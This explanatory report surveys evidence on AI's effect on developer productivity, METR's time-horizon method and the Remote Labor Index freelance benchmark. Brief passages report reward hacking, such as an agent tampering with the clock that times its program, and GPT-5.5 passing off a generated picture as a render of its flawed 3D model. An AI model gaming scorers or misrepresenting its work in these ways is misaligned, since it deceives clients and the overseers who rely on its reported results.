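For METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the models used in the trial, worked alone on 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects. It passed the human authors' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff read 15 of its patches, four of which had passed, and judged none ready to use. All four that passed lacked adequate tests of their own, and three lacked proper documentation.

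The patches still had some value. METR estimated that those that passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes each to fix, and that all 15 would average 42 minutes. The original developers had needed 1.3 hours per task. The repair times are rough guesses by people who did not work on the projects, but if they are roughly right, starting from the AI's draft should have saved time. Yet developers in the same projects were slower with AI.

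Part of the answer may be that developers had to spend time on every draft, including the bad ones. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour by hand, and the AI produces three patches that are ready to use, three that pass the tests but need 25 minutes of repair, and four that the developer throws away before doing the task by hand. The repairs and the tasks done by hand take 315 minutes. If instructing the AI and checking its draft takes 15 minutes per task, the total is 465 minutes instead of 600, a saving of more than a fifth. If it takes 30 minutes, the total is 615 and the developer has lost time. In both cases, the AI passes the tests on six of the ten tasks and a maintainer would accept three patches as they are; only the time spent instructing the AI and checking its drafts differs.

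This also means a better model can help both by producing more good patches and by being reliable enough that people check it less, but a SWE-bench score measures only the first of these.

### Why it felt faster

The developers in the trial predicted reasonably well which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they were wrong about how AI affected those times.

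Nate Rush, one of the trial's authors, told IBM Think's *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain this. Some developers said working with AI was less tiring, so an hour of reading and prompting may feel shorter than 50 minutes of hard concentration. Another possible reason is that developers don't do the same task both with and without AI, so they never see how long the other way would have taken.

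Perceived speed can still matter. People who find their work less tiring may do more of it or stay in the job longer, and someone who believes a tool helps will keep paying for it. But a company that asked these 16 developers whether to buy the tools would have heard that the tools saved a fifth of the time. According to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026), a study of Microsoft's rollout of such tools, self-reports are the most common evidence on developers' productivity.

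### Developers who would not work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, when many developers had started using agents such as Claude Code and Codex that can work through a task on their own. Ten developers returned from the first trial and 47 new ones joined, with more than 800 tasks between them. The newcomers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and younger ones.

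| Trial and participants | Change in time per task with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, 16 developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so on these figures alone AI might have made no difference. METR thinks the real saving was probably larger, because the trial lost the people and tasks for which AI was most useful. More developers than before refused to do half of their work without AI. Pay had also fallen from $150 an hour to $50, which gave them less reason to accept that condition. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take two hours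 with AI and twenty without it.

A single missing task like that can greatly change the measured saving. Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Nine take two hours each with or without AI, and the tenth takes two hours with AI and twenty without. AI cuts the total from 38 hours to 20, or by 47%. If the developer withholds the tenth task from the trial, the measured saving is zero.

Among the tasks that did enter the trial, some developers were less likely to finish those they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of those. If developers gave up on the longest ones, the results would also understate AI's benefit. Developers who ran an agent often worked on something else while they waited, and found it hard to say how many hours they had spent on each task.

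METR's view that the figures understate the benefit is plausible, but the size of the error is unknown. Developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and the first trial showed how wrong such expectations can be. If their judgement was no better in late 2025, some of the missing tasks would also have shown little saving. But developers are less likely to be wrong about saving eighteen hours than about saving ten minutes, and most of the bias probably comes from tasks with large expected savings.

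### What a survey and a code history can add

Because trials without AI had become so hard to run, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, academics, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026 about how AI affected their work. It asked separately how much longer the same tasks would have taken without AI (speed) and how much more useful their work had become to them, their team or their managers (value).

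The median answer was 3 times for speed and, depending on how METR worded the question, between 1.4 and 2 times for value. METR had expected a difference, because people use AI to do things they wouldn't have bothered with before. A researcher might use it to build an interactive display of some data in an hour instead of a week, but the project may hardly benefit.

Even the figures for value may be too high. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR could inspect public work by two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial, though knowing about it may have made them too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

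The survey is more useful for comparing dates. Answering the same question for each date, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. This rise fits the results of the two trials, where the first found a slowdown and the second a possible time saving. But respondents estimated the 2025 figure from memory, and people who are excited about a new tool may underrate the old one. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their predictions with what they later report.

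Epoch AI studied 41 core contributors to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It had three AI models, rather than the developers, estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to produce each accepted change without AI. It then added up the estimates for each developer's working day. The total exceeded 24 hours on 2% of these days in the second quarter of 2025 and on 8% a year later.

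The starting figure amounts to about two days out of 101, and the share was below 1% in the following quarter, so the exact size of the increase means little. The rise during 2026 is better supported because it is based on more than 1,700 working days. But the three AI judges often disagreed, and for the typical change the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. If the true times were twice what the judges estimated, 25% of days in the latest quarter would pass the 24-hour mark instead of 8%, while the share would be below 8% if the judges guessed too high.

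Epoch AI regards its estimates as an upper limit on the time saved. An engineer who produces 30 hours' worth of code in a day may not have saved 22 hours, because without AI the engineer would have written less or found a simpler solution. The method avoids the main weakness of METR's survey because it counts only changes that somebody accepted. It shows that a few people close to the technology now sometimes produce more accepted code in a day than anyone could by hand, but not whether the extra code was worth having.

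### More code, but less extra software

Company records are much larger than those from any trial. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using 300 million work events from 718 firms, including code changes, task lists and calendar entries. Both simple assistants and agents made programmers more productive at coding, but the firms' software output did not rise by as much.

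Review was the obstacle when developers used agents. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. The maintainers in METR's study would recognise this problem. Code that runs but is hard to read may save its writer time, but a colleague then has to spend longer checking it. Studies of open-source projects cited in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* also find that maintainers accept agents' proposed changes less often than people's, although the accepted ones are merged faster.

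If coding takes half of a team's time and AI doubles its speed, the formula given earlier makes the team 1.33 times as fast. If review took another fifth of the time before AI and now takes 50% longer, the team is only 1/(0.25 + 0.3 + 0.3), or 1.18, times as fast, although a developer who measures only the coding would report a doubling.

The gains from AI continue to shrink after code review. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) summarises a study by Demirer and colleagues in which the measured effect of AI became smaller at each step towards something a customer would notice. AI tools increased the number of code changes more than the number of projects or releases to users. More new applications appeared on software marketplaces, but total use of applications did not rise.

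Comparing headline figures for "productivity" is risky because studies measure it differently. Wittig and Mailach (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, found 187 different measures of developers' productivity and related outcomes in the research on AI coding assistants, while a typical study used five. A study that counts code changes and one that times tasks can reach different results even if both are correct.

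### Two trials from late 2026

Researchers have since found ways to run controlled trials even though few developers will give up AI. In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* reported a pilot in which all participants used AI but were randomly assigned different models. They had eight hours of their own working time to make a program for training an AI model run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 got in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast.

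The pilot avoided the bias that spoiled the second trial because nobody had a reason to refuse and nobody could hold back a task. But it compared two models with each other, so it leaves open how either compares with no AI. The task was also unusually favourable to AI. Progress is measured by one number that a computer can calculate in minutes, so the model can quickly check whether an idea worked. Little of the work that maintainers complained about, such as following a project's conventions, affects that number.

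Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a trial that began in March 2026 with social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents. Anthropic gave 400 of them, chosen at random, two months of free access to Claude Code, and followed them and a control group for six months. Those with access started 14% more empirical projects but did not submit or post more papers.

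The trial measured the effect of offering people the tool. Some ignored the offer, and the control group was free to use AI. In the group with access, 42% used AI for data analysis and 34% for cleaning data, compared with 35% and 25% of the control group. The effect of working with an agent could therefore be larger than 14%. Anthropic also followed about 250 researchers who had adopted coding agents on their own initiative, and they produced more research than those who hadn't. But people who rush to try new tools may well have been more productive already, a problem the randomised comparison avoids.

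Six months is a short time in social science, where a paper can take years. Some of the extra projects may still become papers, and others may never be written up because the researchers lack time.

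## Time horizons: measuring AI by the length of the tasks it completes

The trials with developers measured how much people gain from AI help, while METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, concerns what AI can do autonomously. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts the model will succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%. GPT-4, released in 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

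### From timed experts to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR starts with tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that each have written instructions and an automatic scorer. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals with about five years' relevant experience on average to do the task as quickly as they can. The professionals generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI.

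The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For two attempts of one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task.

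METR then chooses a scaffold for the AI model, adjusts it on a small separate set of tasks, and runs the model six times on each task in the main set. The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the successes and failures. If p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, the curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t.

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A larger α means a more capable model, and β sets how steeply the odds fall each time the task doubles in length. At a success rate of 50% the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). The 80% horizon is the length at which the odds of success are four to one. METR gives less weight to each task in a large family of similar ones, so that twenty variants of a puzzle don't count as twenty separate tests.

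Time horizons use human time only to measure difficulty. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the model works alone, and METR finds that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

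### GPT-5 at 50%, 80% and 99%

In August 2025 METR estimated GPT-5's 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted on the forum LessWrong. These two points are enough to recover the slope of the curve. Between 25 and 137 minutes, the odds of success fall from 4 to 1 while the task length doubles log₂(137/25), or 2.45, times. Therefore

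β = ln 4 / log₂(137/25) = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565.

Each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of success by e^(−0.565), or about 0.57. To find the 99% point, set the odds to 99. Since ln 99 is 4.595, that point lies 4.595/0.565, or 8.1, halvings below 137 minutes, which is about 29 seconds. The same calculation gives the other lengths in this table:

| Chance of success | Task length for a human expert |
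|---|---|
| 99% | 29 seconds |
| 90% | 9 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| 20% | 12.5 hours |

Which row is useful depends on the consequences of failure. A 50% success rate may be enough for a criminal who can try again unnoticed, but unattended work requires a rate nearer the top row.

But the 29-second figure is an unreliable extrapolation. If the 80% horizon were 20 minutes instead of 25, the 99% point would be 14 seconds, and if it were 30 minutes, 54 seconds. An error of a fifth in one input roughly halves or doubles the answer. The curve may also have the wrong shape. Nguyen and Fithian used the data to determine how difficulty for AI rises with human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. The extrapolation from 25 minutes to 29 seconds crosses most of that range.

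METR publishes no 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and short tasks are harder to design and time. A few broken tasks would also matter much more. If the scorer rejected correct work on 2% of tasks, no model could reach 99% at any length. Even a model that never failed would need about 300 independent attempts to show that its true success rate was above 99%, since a model at exactly 99% would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. METR's set has 228 tasks of all lengths, and six attempts at the same task are not independent.

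METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. That is plausible, but nobody has measured the growth at higher reliability.

### Half the tasks, or half the attempts

A 50% success rate could mean the model solves half the tasks every time, or that it solves every task half the time. METR reports that actual results fall between the two. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

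If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, someone who could recognise a correct result would get one within six attempts 98% of the time. With METR's split into thirds, their success rate would not rise much above two thirds no matter how many times they retried. But someone who learns to recognise the tasks that the model always solves can rely on it for those tasks far more than if it had a 50% chance on every task.

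This variation between tasks also helps explain why the curve is shallow. If GPT-5 made fatal errors at a constant rate per minute of human work, like the worker with a 95% chance of completing each of 20 steps, a 50% horizon of 137 minutes would imply an 80% horizon of 44 minutes and a 9% chance of finishing an eight-hour task. The fitted curve gives an 80% horizon of 25 minutes and a 26% chance of finishing the eight-hour task. GPT-5 failed at more short tasks and succeeded at more long ones than a constant error rate would predict, which would make sense if some short tasks are hard for AI and some long ones are merely laborious for people.

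### A trend that survives revision better than its points

When METR introduced the method in March 2025, it found that the horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number estimated to take a person eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. It also corrected or dropped tasks with confusing descriptions or faulty scoring. The new set gave faster growth in recent years:

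| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row barely changed, partly because METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models. Extending the trend gives very different results depending on the row used. A doubling every 196 days multiplies the horizon by about 3.6 in a year, and a doubling every 89 days multiplies it by about 17.

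The horizons of individual models changed more than the long-run trend. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and the horizon of the first version of GPT-4 fell from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, although the models themselves were the same. METR attributes most of the changes to the different tasks and to luck in particular runs, and a little to the new software for running the tests. A horizon therefore depends on the set of tasks as well as the model.

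By early 2026, few of the tasks were still too hard for the best models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because finding the 50% point requires a good number of tasks on either side of it, and there were few longer than 12 hours. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks.

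METR responded in November with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The new set includes tasks far longer than any in the old one. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon of a working week comes from this update, and Faisal gives the latest doubling time as roughly 3.6 months. He also notes that most of the human times in the new set are estimates, so the week indicates the rough scale of Astra's time horizon more reliably than its exact distance from Opus 4.6's 12 hours.

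### How long would a person really take?

METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set. It estimated the times for the others, because paying several experts to spend days on the same problem is slow and expensive, and some of the experts fail. Nguyen and Fithian found that 29% of all the tasks lacked a usable measured time. Estimates are therefore most common among the longest tasks, which now determine how the best models compare.

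The small number of long tasks is a separate weakness. *How to game the METR plot*, an online critique of the first version, noted that only 14 tasks fell in the range that mattered for the leading models of the time, and that solving one or two more of them would noticeably lengthen a model's horizon. A rough calculation supports this. If a model solved 7 of the 14 and its curve depended only on those 14 tasks, then with GPT-5's slope, solving one more would raise the horizon by about 40%, and solving two more would double it. The real effect is smaller because the other tasks also help determine the curve.

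Most of those 14 were security exercises and machine learning problems. According to the critique, AI companies focus on these areas when they train their models, probably for reasons unrelated to METR's chart, so the horizon may grow faster than the models' skill at work the companies focus on less.

Even measured times can mislead. METR averages only successful attempts, so if two engineers finish in three hours and two others give up after eight, the task counts as three hours long. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's recruits were systematically fast or slow by as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

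Another bias works the opposite way. The professionals METR times are new to each task, as a new employee or freelancer would be. Someone who had worked on the same code for years would often finish sooner, so METR thinks its human times are probably too long for people with that experience. The open-source developers in the early-2025 trial had that experience, which is one reason the trial could find a slowdown even though time horizons looked impressive at the time.

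The doubling time is much more robust, changing by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every model's horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that changes with task length can distort the trend. For example, ErnestScribbler notes that METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which METR's public data cannot rule out. The longest tasks would then look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the horizon would appear to grow more slowly than it does.

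The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is a distortion of this kind. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Equal distances on METR's chart therefore don't represent equal progress, at least for models with horizons below half an hour. Above that, difficulty rises roughly in step with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, as METR's formula assumes.

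### Passing the scorer without doing the task

When tasks are scored automatically, a model can score well without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a program run faster could tamper with the clock that times the program. Longer tasks probably give more opportunities for this, because the agent takes more actions, can access more files and produces a result that is harder to check by eye.

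METR searches its runs for such tricks with language models, with keywords and by hand. Several people then review the suspicious runs and rescore them where necessary. The January revision also removed or repaired tasks that were easy to exploit. By the arithmetic above, two undeserved successes among 14 long tasks could nearly double a model's horizon, so the figures for the best models depend heavily on how well the reviewers catch these tricks. More capable models may also be better at hiding them.

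Unfair failures can also lower a model's measured time horizon. A model that uses up its text allowance halfway through a long task counts as failing, even if it was on course to finish, so METR checks whether the allowance was large enough.

### Untidy work and other fields

METR's tasks come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success. METR's first time-horizon paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was much shorter when maintainers judged its code than when automated tests did. METR also found that horizons in other fields grew exponentially in a similar way, but their lengths were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude, so the same model might have a horizon of days in one occupation and minutes in another. The method also fits paid freelance projects poorly.

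Agents' success rates vary widely by task, even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how agents perform on the work of the company's own researchers. Drawing on that paper, Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. They handled 79% of tasks that involved checking a model's training run, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

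In OpenAI's everyday research, agents succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, which would put their 50% horizon at around two to three hours. That is less than a tenth of the horizon METR found for GPT-6 Astra, which was a working week. The comparison is rough because OpenAI's figure covers agents in general and its staff chose which tasks to hand over.

In the November update, METR also tested models on work that no program can score. It asked them to design new tests of AI that its researchers could use, and had staff judge the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and that models were also worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. But according to Faisal, METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every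 model from a year earlier had been clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to fit a trend yet.

One explanation for the gap is how companies train models. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, works best when a computer can check the answer. It suits programming and mathematics well, but not choosing a research direction, because judging that choice may take years and experts may still disagree.

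### Hours instead of percentages

An ordinary benchmark score depends on how hard its makers made the questions. A rise from 60% to 80% on one test can't be compared with a rise from 20% to 40% on another, and once a test saturates, it can't measure further progress. The time people need to complete tasks gives tests of different difficulty a common scale, so METR can put GPT-2, with a horizon of seconds, on the same chart as models that do days of work. METR can also add longer tasks when the old ones become too easy, although the January revision shows that measurements from the old and new task sets don't match perfectly.

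Epoch AI's alternative, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into a single score. Nguyen and Fithian see a trade-off between time horizons and the index. The index can draw on far more tests because it doesn't require measuring how long each question takes a human, but its points have no meaning outside the index.

The growth rate is also an observation. The method fits the curves without using release dates, so it does not force the points into an exponential. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the points form one.

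Time horizons also let people make forecasts that later evidence can contradict. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software had been much too cautious. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon is around 40 hours, near the top of her range with weeks left in the year, though METR measured it on different tasks. A forecast of the score on an older coding benchmark would have been less informative, because the score had little room left to rise.

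### Why a horizon is a poor forecast of automation

METR gives three reasons why an eight-hour horizon would not let AI take over jobs with an eight-hour day. The human completion times come from people new to the work, the tasks come from a few technical fields, and most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Reliability is another obstacle, since a system with an eight-hour horizon would still fail about half of the tasks of that length, and few employers would accept that failure rate.

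Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference. He compares horizons at 80% success on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that METR's chart would imply for models of similar overall ability. On real work, the horizons are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and 9 minutes at Google. METR's chart would imply horizons 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, implies horizons more than 100 times as long as those on real work.

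Naam took the implied horizons from estimates that convert scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR's measurements, so errors in the conversion add to any real gap. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete, such as a request that rests on a mistaken assumption. METR tries to remove such tasks, but ordinary work contains them. If 15% of tasks were impossible, a model would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. On GPT-5's curve, that alone would cut the 80% horizon from 25 minutes to less than 5, while the 50% horizon would fall only from 137 minutes to 88. This may partly explain why the gap at OpenAI looks so much wider at 80% than at 50%.

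The gap's effect on forecasts depends on whether horizons for real work grow as fast as METR's. If both double every 3.6 months, a model whose horizon for real work is 33 times shorter than the chart implies is about five doublings, or 18 months, behind. By the same reasoning, if the human completion times are off by a factor of 2.3, a forecast shifts by only about four months. The factor of 33 therefore matters much more for judging what today's model can do than for predicting when AI will manage a year-long project, where it adds 18 months to the forecast.

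Naam argues that they don't. He finds that the horizon for OpenAI's internal work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, and Faisal reports that the gap between the two has roughly tripled since June. But at one doubling every 3.6 months, METR's horizon would grow only about 2.2 times in four months, so its gap with OpenAI's internal work would not have tripled even if AI had made no progress on that work. Some of the widening must therefore come from the extrapolated estimates rising faster than METR's trend.

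People may also have changed the kind of work they give to AI. As agents improve, employees tend to hand over harder and vaguer jobs, which can hold down the measured success rate even as the agents become more useful. Testing each new model on the same set of real tasks would avoid this problem. Epoch AI has tested six models on tasks from its own work. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, met the standard it sets for its employees. Repeating that test on later models would give a growth rate to compare with METR's.

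## Paid freelance projects

A freelance job is easier to turn into a test than a job inside a company, because the client's instructions, the files and the finished product fit into one folder. The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of 240 such projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, built it with the data company Scale AI.

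For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, a large online marketplace, and paid an average of $41 for each sample of past work. These freelancers had an average of 89 earlier jobs on the site. The team discarded more than half of the 550 projects it collected this way and added about thirty from elsewhere on the web. The projects include animations, architectural plans, product designs, music, data analysis and web games. The professionals reported spending a median of 11.5 hours per project and a mean of 28.9. The median price was $200, and the whole set cost $143,991.

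An AI system gets the brief and the client's files and has to produce the finished work without help. Three human evaluators then assess each project, and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's and good enough for a reasonable client to accept. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could meet the items on the list and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to having evaluators judge the work as a whole.

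The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time. However, almost all of the AI systems' work failed at first, and two people who each accepted 3% of projects at random would also agree about 94% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The high agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators would pick the same successes. As a safeguard, the team rechecked every result marked as a success.

The professional's work gets a perfect score by definition, but a second freelancer given the same brief would not always match it. In METR's study of coding patches, maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that their projects had merged years before. Freelancers who sell samples of their work also probably choose the ones they are proud of. An AI system as good as a typical professional might therefore score well below 100%.

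### From 6 projects to 99

The best automation rate has risen about sixteenfold in just over a year. The last column converts each rate into a number of projects.

| Date | Best system | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
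| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The July result comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The October result comes from the leaderboard of Scale Labs, which runs the human evaluations. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports the November figure, which comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with others.

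Small differences on this benchmark mean little. Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only one project in October. If the 240 projects were a random sample of similar work, the 95% interval around Fable 5's 15.8% would run from about 12% to 21%. But the rise from July to November is far too large to be due to chance.

Some of the rise may come from better elicitation. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first systems had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives those systems' budget as $30 per project. By July, a system had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5 because it costs more for the same amount of text. A second AI agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

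But the older Claude Opus 4.5 had a much longer time limit and more programs than the first systems, and it completed only 3.75% of projects. In July, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in much the same setup as Fable 5. Better models therefore probably account for much of the gain.

### A ring that looks right

One client wanted a new version of an engagement ring, with a marquise-cut stone (a narrow oval with two pointed ends) in place of the rectangular one. The client supplied a photograph and a table of specifications, and asked for an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold.

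Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier models' rings, and its flaw shows only on closer inspection. The prongs, the small metal claws that hold the stone, have a simple rounded shape that the Center for AI Safety calls low-effort. The points of a marquise stone chip easily, and jewellers often protect them with V-shaped prongs, so the prongs' shape can affect how long the ring lasts as well as how it looks. A client would have to send the design back or pay someone to redo the setting. The project counts as a failure, even though Fable 5 got much of it right.

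GPT-5.5's attempt at another project was more deceptive. The client supplied a scanned floor plan, photographs and measurements, and wanted a clean plan, furniture layouts and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator instead of from its 3D model, which was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture might have paid for the work and found the problem later.

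Most failures at the benchmark's launch were cruder. When Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' comments, they found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI systems' work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupt or unusable files in 17.6%. One example was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Any client would notice that at once, but might need to know something about jewellery to notice a badly designed prong.

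### A judge tuned on older models

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opens both versions of a project, inspects them and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work of four older systems, in line with the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then tried the judge on two newer models:

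| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

The judge accepted about 43 of GPT-5.5's projects and 45 of Opus 4.8's, while people accepted 15 and 20. So even if the judge accepted every project that people accepted, more than half of its acceptances for each model were wrong.

The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, with a rank correlation of 0.90. A developer could use it to check whether a new version is better than the last, but it would badly mislead someone deciding whether to send AI work to clients unchecked.

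The Center for AI Safety thinks the judge fails because it lacks the same skills that the models it grades lack. To catch GPT-5.5's fake picture, it would have to open the 3D project in the right program and examine the shapes. The reviewing agent in the July setup may also have contributed. If a model revises its work until an AI reviewer approves it, the remaining flaws will tend to be ones that AI reviewers miss. Running the judge on the same models' work without the reviewing agent would show how much the agent contributes to the judge's failures.

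### Longer projects were no harder

GPT-6 Astra has a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tasks, yet it completed only 20.8% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, half of which took a professional 11.5 hours or less. The Center for AI Safety tried to apply METR's method to the July results, but it did not fit. METR fits its curve on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, but success rates on the freelance projects stayed flat or rose slightly as human working time increased.

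If a model succeeds on 16% of projects regardless of length, there is no length at which it succeeds half the time. If its success rate rises with length, the formula gives a length *above* which the model usually succeeds, which is the reverse of what a time horizon is supposed to mean.

With only 15 to 38 successes per model, a gentle decline in success as projects get longer could have gone unnoticed, but one as steep as GPT-5's on METR's tasks would have been hard to miss. At that rate, GPT-5's odds of success would fall almost tenfold between a 3-hour project and a 48-hour one.

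For work this varied, the time a job takes a person is a poor measure of how hard it is for a model. Current models can't do some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a game in real time. They can finish some digital art and code in minutes that would take a person hours. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that multimedia work takes people so long because it involves many fiddly details. One freelancer reported spending 60 hours modeling a pair of earbuds in 3D and making five short animations of them. The freelancers' reported hours may be inaccurate, but they correlate well with the prices charged, so they are unlikely to be mostly noise.

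### Why GDPval scores are so much higher

AI does far better on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Teams of experts wrote 30 tasks for each occupation, 1,320 in all. One task is to prepare a price quotation for medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim based on two investigators' findings. Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and choose the better one or declare a tie.

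Brand and Burnham report that the top GDPval score in February 2026 was 74%, by GPT-5.2 Pro, which won 60% of its comparisons with professionals and tied 14%. The record on the Remote Labor Index at the time was 4.2%. Today's models probably score higher than 74% on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.6 had already clearly beaten another version of GPT-5.2 on a variant of GDPval run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. But that variant uses an AI judge to compare models only with one another, so its results don't show how often they match a professional.

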